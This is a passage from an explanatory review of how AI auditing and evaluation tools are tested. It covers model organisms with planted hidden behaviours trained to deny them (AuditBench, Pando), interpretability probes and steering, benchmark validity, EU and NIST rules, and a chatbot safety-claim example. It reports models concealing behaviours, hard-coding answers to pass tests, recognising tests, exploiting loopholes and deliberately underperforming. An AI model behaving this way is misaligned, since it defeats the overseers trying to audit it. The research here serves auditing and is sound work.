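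The tools also generally did best when they had a reference model. Without one, the logit lens gave relevant words less than 0.1% probability in every OLMo model in the study. In the model trained only on example answers about submarines, the lens's last-layer reading was 68.7% with a reference model and about 0.001% without one. A company investigating a behaviour that arose during years of development may have no reference model that lacks the behaviour but is otherwise the same.

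### Damage from training

Wang and his co-authors approach the problem from the other side and ask whether planting a behaviour damages the model. They propose three groups of checks, comparing the model with the original:

1. The model should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
2. It should keep its general abilities. They measure knowledge with MMLU and the quality of its conversation with another benchmark, MT-Bench.
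3. Its reasoning and internal activity should look natural. For reasoning, an AI judge tries to tell the two models' written solutions to mathematics problems apart, and 50% accuracy means that it can't. For internal activity, they convert the average difference between the models into words and count how many relate to the planted behaviour.

Models that show a behaviour equally often can score very differently on the other checks. The judge could identify reasoning from the released Pando models about 77% of the time. Wang and his co-authors retrained all 80 models with DPO, using the same hidden rules, and the figure fell to about 55%. On MT-Bench, the released models reached about 86% of the original Gemma's score, and the retrained ones about 94%.

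Such side effects can make a tool look better or worse than it is. In OLMo models trained on documents about cakes, 23% to 25% of the words decoded from the average difference concerned the planted subject, such as "recipe", compared with almost none for the other five training methods. A tool that reads these differences would have an unrealistically easy task on the models trained on documents. But a released Pando model that had learned to answer only yes or no gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who relied on its explanations would do worse than with a model that could still hold a conversation.

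### Do the checks predict which tools work?

Wang and his co-authors also tested whether damage to a model affects what the tools can find in it. On 19 of the Lottery's OLMo models, they compared scores on the checks with the success of the logit lens and activation oracles, after subtracting the average for each planted behaviour. The success of the logit lens without a reference model had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.92), 0.61 with MT-Bench and 0.58 with natural reasoning. So the lens tended to work better on the less damaged models, although one might expect damage to make the planted behaviour stand out.

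Most of the correlation between MMLU scores and clear lens readings comes from the training method. Models trained with DPO usually had both higher MMLU scores and clearer lens readings than models trained on answers or documents, so any other difference between these methods could explain the correlation. It therefore doesn't show that keeping a model's abilities intact makes its behaviour easier to read. The correlation also largely disappeared when the lens had a reference model (0.16), and activation oracles showed no clear correlation in either set-up.

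The lens readings used in the correlation were probably also very low. In the original study's tests without a reference model, the highest readings came from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues considered them no better than noise. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it can be high even if every score is too low to help an auditor.

Among the 80 released Pando models, those with higher MMLU and MT-Bench scores were easier for every AI agent to diagnose, probably because their hidden rules were simpler. A simple rule is easier to guess, and training a model to follow it does less damage to the model. The baseline agent also did better on the higher-scoring models, although it saw only ten answers and never interacted with the model, so the model's general abilities could not have affected its success. Once the analysis controlled for how simple each rule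 was, no correlation between the models' abilities and the agents' success remained significant.

Comparing each released model with its retrained version avoids this problem, because the rule stays the same. Changes in the four ability and naturalness scores together explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved, beyond what tree depth explained. For most of the other eight methods, the score changes were not reliably linked to improvement. They were linked for a circuit-tracing tool, but that result was not robust to leaving out single models.

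Wang and his co-authors also trained a new set of medical models, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, each with one planted bias about a patient's sex, age or race. In 163 of these models, they measured how many of the words found by the Jacobian lens related to the bias. Higher MT-Bench scores correlated with more such words for the racial bias (0.29) but fewer for sex and age (−0.40 and −0.49). Researchers can therefore treat a poor score on the checks as a warning that a model is unusual, but they can't use it to predict whether the model will make a tool look too good or too bad.

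### Building better test models

One of their recommendations is to use DPO instead of supervised training on example answers. In the medical models, DPO preserved medical knowledge better for all three biases. It also produced some of the hardest cases in the Lottery, both in integrated training and in training teachers for distillation.

Researchers disagree about whether to add unrelated data. Minder and co-authors recommend it because it weakened the trace of narrow training. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent benefit. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, adding unrelated data made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and about as easy to find in four. Most of their unrelated examples came from a data set that was about 36% duplicates, which may have affected this result. In the medical models, adding chat data made the reasoning easier to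 distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the style of the added data. Bullet points appeared in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% of the original model's. Wang and co-authors therefore advise against adding chat data unless there is a particular reason to.

They also propose merging the fine-tuned model with the original. If W₀ is the original value of a parameter and W₁ its value after fine-tuning, the merged value is

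W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

Merging at q = 0.8 keeps 80% of the change that training made to each parameter, so a parameter that training moved from 0.50 to 0.60 ends up at 0.58. In one model with the age bias, merging at q = 0.8 left the bias about as common as before, at roughly three quarters of the relevant cases. At q = 0.6, the bias became too rare for the model to be useful. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

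All these checks measure realism by how close a model stays to the original. That makes sense for detecting crude damage, but a behaviour that develops naturally may also change a model's style or abilities. Emergent misalignment, for example, affects answers on many unrelated subjects. Wang and his co-authors also warn that researchers could optimise a model to pass the checks without making it more realistic.

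Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models built in many ways, with behaviours of equal strength. Suppose tool A finds 90% of behaviours planted with example answers and 10% of those planted by integrated training, while tool B finds 50% of each. A would rank far above B on a benchmark that used only example answers, and a developer who relied on that ranking would choose the wrong tool if their own model was more like those made by integrated training. Testing on both kinds of model would at least show that the ranking depends on how the behaviour was planted, even if nobody knew which kind was closer to reality.

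### From small test models to large ones

The Lottery's models have about 1 billion parameters and the Pando models about 2 billion. The results show that a tool's success can depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model. They don't show how strong this effect would be in a model hundreds of times as large. Larger models might represent a planted behaviour more clearly, or training might change them in subtler ways. Szablewski and colleagues call for replication at larger scales and with behaviours that matter for safety, because their small models probably could not support sophisticated deception.

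The tests on the medical models used larger models, but they covered different behaviours and did not repeat the comparison of seven training methods. A direct check would be to plant the same behaviours by the same methods in models of several sizes, then measure whether the methods that hide a behaviour best in small models also do so in large ones.

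## Explanation tools: do they help someone do a task?

A faithful explanation can still be useless. Suppose a bank suspects that its loan model penalises applicants from one district. A tool might correctly list the 3,000 internal features that were active for an application, including one for the district, but the bank's analyst would never find it among the others.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that researchers mostly optimise technical measures such as faithfulness, while users have practical goals such as finding a bug, and that few studies connect the two. They compare explanation tools to medical tests. An X-ray shows fractures and a heart monitor shows an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a doctor a general understanding of the patient's health. An explanation tool likewise needs a specific use, such as checking whether an image model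 recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them.

They also want researchers to show that simpler methods fail at the task before using an explanation tool. Suppose auditors find 40% of hidden faults by chatting with a model and 50% when they also have the tool. The tool seems to add 10 percentage points, but if the auditors could find 55% by spending the same time on a larger set of prompts, they would do better without it.

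### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much various tools help an AI agent discover a behaviour it has not been told about. The team, mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety.

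They planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two kinds of training with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. The model learned the behaviour either from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or from 40,000 invented documents that described it. After this training, the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only example answers without a confession. The other, called KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

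The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, change its standing instructions and, in most runs, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

The black-box tools use only the model's input and output text. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. The five white-box tools read or change the model's internal activity: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering.

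| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box and used another model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

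The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle only gave readings from a fixed set of 50 prompts, whereas the agent could tailor the generated prompts to its current hypothesis. This comparison therefore doesn't show that a model's internal activity contains less useful information than its answers. An agent that could choose the prompts for a sparse autoencoder might do better.

### The effect of training method

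How a model was trained made a large difference. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the simpler secrecy training, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given KTO. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points.

Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The high rates on the first two groups are unsurprising, because those models were trained on thousands of texts about their own behaviour, and text completion tends to make a model produce similar texts. If a behaviour develops by accident, the training data may contain no such texts to reproduce.

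The effect of white-box tools also depended on how the model was trained. On document-trained models with the simpler secrecy training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They changed it by less than a percentage point on the equivalent conversation-trained models, and lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO.

All these figures come from 14 behaviours in one base model, so the thousands of runs are less evidence than they seem.

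### From evidence to a correct guess

Before running the agent, the researchers tested each tool separately. In one test, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a fixed set of the tool's outputs and asked it for ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge that knew the behaviour decided which outputs were strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

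One cause is that agents do not use the tools enough. The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Some tools also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. With Petri's transcripts, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as without them. It found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found excessive concern for animals in 37, down from 60.

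The agent can also see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A judge who knows the answer will recognise the clue, so testing the evidence on its own makes the agent's task look easier than it is.

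Explanation tools did help in individual cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. It did so in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with generated prompts for text completion or prefilling. The sparse autoencoder therefore looks valuable compared with ordinary chat, but an auditor with those other tools would not need it.

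Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and a more capable agent might use all the tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the benefit of generated prompts to shrink as agents improve.

### Detecting a known property

Developers who know what they are looking for, such as harmful requests, can label some examples and train a linear probe on the model's internal activity. They can instead train the probe on a few features from a sparse autoencoder. If those features match the model's own concepts, the probe should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, so it should work better when the training examples are few, mislabelled or unlike the cases it is later used on.

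Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders help on 113 data sets. They imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new data. With plenty of examples, the practitioner chose the sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having the option slightly lowered average performance. Having the option also gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, ordinary probes did better when examples were mislabelled or unfamiliar. One sparse autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French.

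The same study shows how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage. When all probes used only the last token of each text, those based on sparse autoencoders beat ordinary probes 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when they could use the whole text and ordinary probes still could not. It fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could use the whole text too.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests inside jailbreaks, then tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks and on harmless requests that looked harmful. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999. A probe based on a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the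 autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

Marks, whose team ran the 2025 auditing game, objects that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better probes, because the model may not use the concept of "harmful intent" as the data labellers define it. Smith and colleagues agree that they can't tell whether the features are poor or the concept is complicated. Which it is matters for understanding models, but a company that only needs a detector should use the ordinary probe either way.

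### Changing behaviour

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways to detect a concept and ways to make a model include it in its answers. They used two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. For steering, a judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

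or zero if any part is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a perfectly fluent answer without the concept gets nothing.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
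| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, a very simple method, subtracts the model's average internal activity on texts without a concept from its average on texts with it, and uses the result as a probe or steering vector. It beat sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering the model. Much of the autoencoders' shortfall in detection came from poor labels, since choosing features with labelled examples raised their AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words detected concepts about as well without looking inside the model, so these texts were a fairly easy test. Choosing features that were better at detection did not improve steering.

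*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers an explanation. It reports that most features either respond to a concept in the input or push the output towards one, and few do both. A label based on the texts that activate a feature is therefore a poor guide to its effect in steering. When the researchers kept only features with a strong effect on the output, sparse autoencoders beat every other method that changes internal activity in tests at one AxBench layer, and reached 90.7% of the best such method's score at another. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) improved on that selection method in three models by choosing features according to how much they change the model's confidence in its next token.

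Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature. Their scores were close to AxBench's published score for LoRA but still below prompting. However, they did not run LoRA on their own, simpler labels. Prompting scored higher on those labels than on the original ones, so LoRA might have too. The study shows that the original test underestimated sparse autoencoders, but not that they equal fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than in products.

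### People looking for an unknown fault

In 2022 Adebayo and co-authors tested whether explanations can reveal a model's faulty shortcut to someone who does not already know what to look for. They trained models to rely on planted cues, including a blurred background, and tried three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, scores for human concepts, and lists of influential training examples. The explanations were ineffective at revealing unknown cues, especially ones as hard to see as blur. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a cue in models that did not rely on it, which could cause false alarms.

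Teams in the 2025 auditing game used sparse autoencoders, but Marks has since acknowledged that semantic search, which finds training texts by their meaning, was a good baseline there. So the teams could have learned some of the same things without sparse autoencoders.

Another 2025 game, run by Taylor and co-authors, gives some support to examining a model's internals. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough for human teams to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such a model's wrong answers may look ordinary, whereas many of the behaviours in AuditBench show up in conversation. We can't tell from either game how much a typical user would benefit, because the players were specialists and there were few teams. Organisers also can't repeat a game with players who already know the answer, which is one reason Sheshadri and colleagues used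 an AI agent.

### Discovery and detection

Defenders of sparse autoencoders argue that these tools are mainly useful for helping researchers work out what to look for, which comparisons with probes don't test. A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels, but a probe needs labelled examples, so nobody can train one for a problem they have not thought of.

Smith and colleagues had such an experience with their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set alone contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before comparing the methods, and doubt that they would have noticed this one with linear probes alone. The ordinary probe's excellent result may therefore be partly due to the tool it outperformed, since that tool helped them find the flaw.

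Kantamneni and colleagues found a comparable flaw in a data set of human and AI-written texts. A sparse autoencoder feature that separated the two responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. But an ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when run over 2.8 million tokens of general text. Sparse autoencoders did have an advantage on a grammar data set where a quarter of the labels were wrong, according to a vote of three language models. A single feature was right considerably more often than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences.

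Marks sees more value in a third use, correcting a known fault when developers lack data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier learns to identify professions from biographies in which all the nurses are women and all the professors are men. Its developers can find and remove its features for gender without collecting examples of male nurses, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well in this case. Another participant in the discussion doubts that the problem will often arise, since a developer willing to put that much effort into interpretability could usually collect the missing data.

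AuditBench tests discovery more directly, because the agent does not know the behaviour in advance. Sparse autoencoders added little overall in this test. However, the behaviours were planted, and the agent often failed to follow up on what the tool showed.

Developers also use these tools to audit models before release. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that the company's auditors consider the tools worth their time, but it doesn't show what they would have missed without them. A developer could measure that by giving the tools to a random half of its auditors and comparing the problems each half finds.

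## Reviews of practice and official requirements

Many researchers who publish a benchmark give little evidence of what its scores mean. *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean and colleagues, examines how common this is in 445 papers, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that did not test language models' abilities, which left 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept 445.

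The experts answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark. To check how consistent the answers were, the team had 46 papers reviewed twice. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time, so the figures below are approximate, even those given with decimals.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
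|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Many benchmarks also used whatever questions were easy to get. The review's example is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with larger numbers.

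Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models having seen the questions, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. A tester might follow the second recommendation by checking separately whether a model can produce the required answer format, so that a formatting mistake does not count as bad reasoning.

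The checklist would improve most benchmarks, but no item requires comparing scores with later behaviour in deployment. The review also covers only conference papers, and just 8.1% of the benchmarks concern alignment. It therefore provides little evidence about the unpublished tests companies use to decide whether to release a model.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that testing before release has also become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long task. A high score on difficult questions is therefore weak evidence that a system can do work that looks easier.

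### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. When Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) examined this requirement, no standards existed for the quality of the evaluations. They proposed internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability as standards.

The EU's Code of Practice now includes the first three. Independent experts drafted its section on testing, the Safety and Security Chapter, for the European Commission (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, which is binding. The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026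 as the date from which the Commission can enforce them, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it. On that timetable, the duty to evaluate is already enforceable in December 2026, and following the Code's standard of validity remains one accepted way to meet it.

Under the Code, an evaluation has external validity if its results are "suitably calibrated" to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company may show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real world. This documentation helps readers judge the test, but it does not show how much each difference matters. OpenAI learned that its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low only by comparing it with real traffic. The Code offers documentation as an example, so a company could also submit a record of its past forecasts and their outcomes.

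The Code defines internal validity more broadly than König and colleagues do, because it includes what they call statistical validity. Its examples include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating tests under different conditions, and limiting the model's ability to evade oversight. It also lists using reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings", but the definition does not explain how to establish that the traces do this. A company could edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as expected.

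Signatories must also try to bring out everything the model can do. Their testers should be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and should give it the tools it will have in real use. Under the Code, 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Here too, evidence about one model stands in for evidence about another. Capability scores are reasonable evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave, because narrow training can make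 a model misaligned without making it more capable. The company would then have to notice the difference in behaviour by other means to know that the exemption does not apply.

After release, signatories monitor their models and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The deadlines range from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. A report must cover the chain of events, the cause and any related near misses. It does not have to include how many times people used the model, so the reports alone would not be enough to calculate a rate of incidents.

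### Guidance from NIST and the international network

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark to suit the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation goal.

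A companion publication, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. The trade publication Executive Gov reports that the two can differ and need separate calculations. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and over ten runs a model always gets the same 80 right. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%. But a different 100 questions of the same kind might have been easier or harder, and the standard error from that source is

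√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. Its generalized accuracy could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, and more runs on the same questions would not narrow the range.

NIST recommends estimating this with generalized linear mixed models, and tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In a simple version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + d,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a reflects the model's ability and d how easy the question is. The analyst treats the values of d as a random sample from a larger population of questions. This gives a better estimate for similar questions, but it can't show that the questions resemble what users ask.

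Two later NIST drafts deal more directly with deployment. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of an AI system's real-world effects. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI system ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

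That centre has already worked with the company Scale AI on a chemistry benchmark, DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Scale's research lead as saying that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. The benchmark has 600 questions, and the best models answer about 67% of them correctly. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues showed that such scores are not enough to measure uplift.

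Government institutes from ten members, including the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, also cooperate in a network called NAAIMES. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance in July. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) covers only automated evaluations. It leaves out red teaming, most questions specific to agents, and the interpretation of results, including what a score implies about deployment.

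| Document | Binding? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty to evaluate | Yes, for the most advanced models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | No | One way of complying with the Act |
| NIST AI 800-2, benchmarks | No | Draft of January 2026, comments closed in March |
| NIST AI 200-2, TEVV-Athlon | No | Draft of August 2026, comments closed in October |
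| NIST SP 2400-801, uplift | No | Draft of November 2026, open for comments until 22 February |
| NAAIMES guidance | No | Published in July 2026 |

### How regulators validate chemical tests

Chemical regulators have faced a similar problem for decades, because they use tests on cells and animals to predict harm to people. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes standard test methods. Its members accept one another's results if laboratories follow these methods and good laboratory practice, so a poor test could mislead regulators in many countries. In its 2005 guidance on validating new methods, the OECD therefore asks for evidence that a test is reliable and relevant for a defined purpose.

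One of these tests replaces rabbits with small pieces of human skin tissue grown in a laboratory. A technician applies a chemical and measures how many cells survive. The chemical counts as an irritant if no more than half as many survive as in untreated tissue.

To validate such a test, several laboratories try it on the same chemicals under code names, so that nobody knows which result to expect. If three laboratories test 20 chemicals and all agree on 18, the test is fairly reliable. Judging its relevance requires comparing the results with what is already known about the chemicals. If the test correctly identifies nine of ten known irritants and eight of ten harmless substances, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%. These results apply only to the effect and the types of chemical that the validation covered, so a good test for skin irritation does not show whether a substance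 causes cancer.

Much of this would work for AI. Several teams could test the same model using the same written instructions, with graders who do not know which model they are grading. They could also test older models whose behaviour in deployment is already known, as the equivalent of reference chemicals. The main obstacle is that usually only the developer knows how those models behaved.

But a chemical stays the same between the validation study and its use, whereas developers replace or update their models every few months. Unlike a chemical, a model may also recognise a test or be trained to pass it. By the time several laboratories had validated a fixed set of prompts, newer models might have been trained on those prompts, and the models in the study might have been withdrawn.

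It makes more sense to validate the procedure that produces a forecast, such as deployment simulation. The prompts can then change with each release. But each release adds only one comparison between forecast and outcome for each behaviour, so evidence builds up slowly. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT covered three releases.

### Evidence for one claim

Suppose a gas boiler manufacturer wants to claim that its new support chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The EU Code's safety chapter covers general-purpose models, not products that other companies build on them, so the manufacturer would not have to follow it. It could still use the same principles to gather evidence for its claim.

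It first has to define the claim. Advice is dangerous if following it could cause serious injury, for example by opening a sealed gas valve or keeping a boiler on after smelling gas. Two gas engineers decide doubtful cases. The claim covers one version of the underlying model with fixed instructions and manuals, used by British customers writing in English about boilers already on sale. It applies to whole conversations, not single replies.

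Next, the company uses deployment simulation to forecast how the new chatbot will behave. It takes 100,000 recent conversations with the old chatbot, has the new one rewrite each reply in turn, and counts a conversation as dangerous if any of the new replies is dangerous. An AI grader flags possible cases for the engineers to confirm. In a separate check on known dangerous replies, the grader caught 80%.

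With no failures, the rule of three would require about 30,000 conversations with a perfect grader, or 37,000 with this one. If the test finds some failures, it has to be larger:

| Dangerous conversations found | Conversations needed to support the claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37,000 |
| 1 | 59,000 |
| 2 | 79,000 |
| 3 | 97,000 |

The company therefore decides in advance that the chatbot passes if the 100,000 conversations contain at most three confirmed failures. It can't keep adding conversations until the result looks good, because that would make a lucky pass more likely. Even a chatbot whose true failure rate is half the limit would average four detected failures and pass only about 43% of the time. If the company expects a rate that close to the limit, it should plan a larger test.

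The test finds two dangerous conversations. After allowing for those the grader missed, the company forecasts 0.25 per 10,000 conversations, with an upper bound of about 0.8. Before release, it records the forecast, the definition, the grader's instructions and the date with an outside body. It also asks a second team to independently grade a sample that includes the two failures and many conversations the grader did not flag.

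Anyone could have predicted that the new chatbot would fail as often as the old one, so the forecast should be compared with that baseline. The old chatbot had 14 confirmed failures in its last 300,000 conversations, or about 0.6 per 10,000 after the same correction. To decide whether to use a chatbot at all, the company would need to compare the chatbot's advice with the advice its human staff give.

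After release, the company grades the first 300,000 real conversations by the same rules, and the engineers confirm 12 failures. The corrected rate is 0.5 per 10,000, with an upper bound of about 0.8, so the claim holds. The forecast was half the corrected rate, and the old rate was closer. A forecast based on two failures is very uncertain, so this doesn't show that the simulation is biased. But the company can't yet say that its simulation predicts better than last quarter's figures.

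The same grader could miss the same failures before and after release, so the engineers also read conversations it did not flag. They concentrate on those that mention smells, leaks or alarms, because failures are so rare that a random sample of 5,000 conversations would probably contain none. The company also checks accident reports and complaints, which do not depend on the grader.

Some changes would void the result. If the supplier updates the model or the company rewrites its instructions, the company must repeat the simulation. A new boiler or language would create situations that the old conversations do not cover, so engineers would have to write new test conversations. More emergencies in winter would change the mix of questions, but the company could correct for that by reweighting. A new grader would have to regrade the old conversations before anyone compared the two periods.

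At 100,000 conversations a month, the check after release takes three months. If the supplier replaces its model every four months, the company can rely on the confirmed result for only one month before it needs a new forecast. The company can still add the completed check to its record of how well its forecasting procedure predicts.
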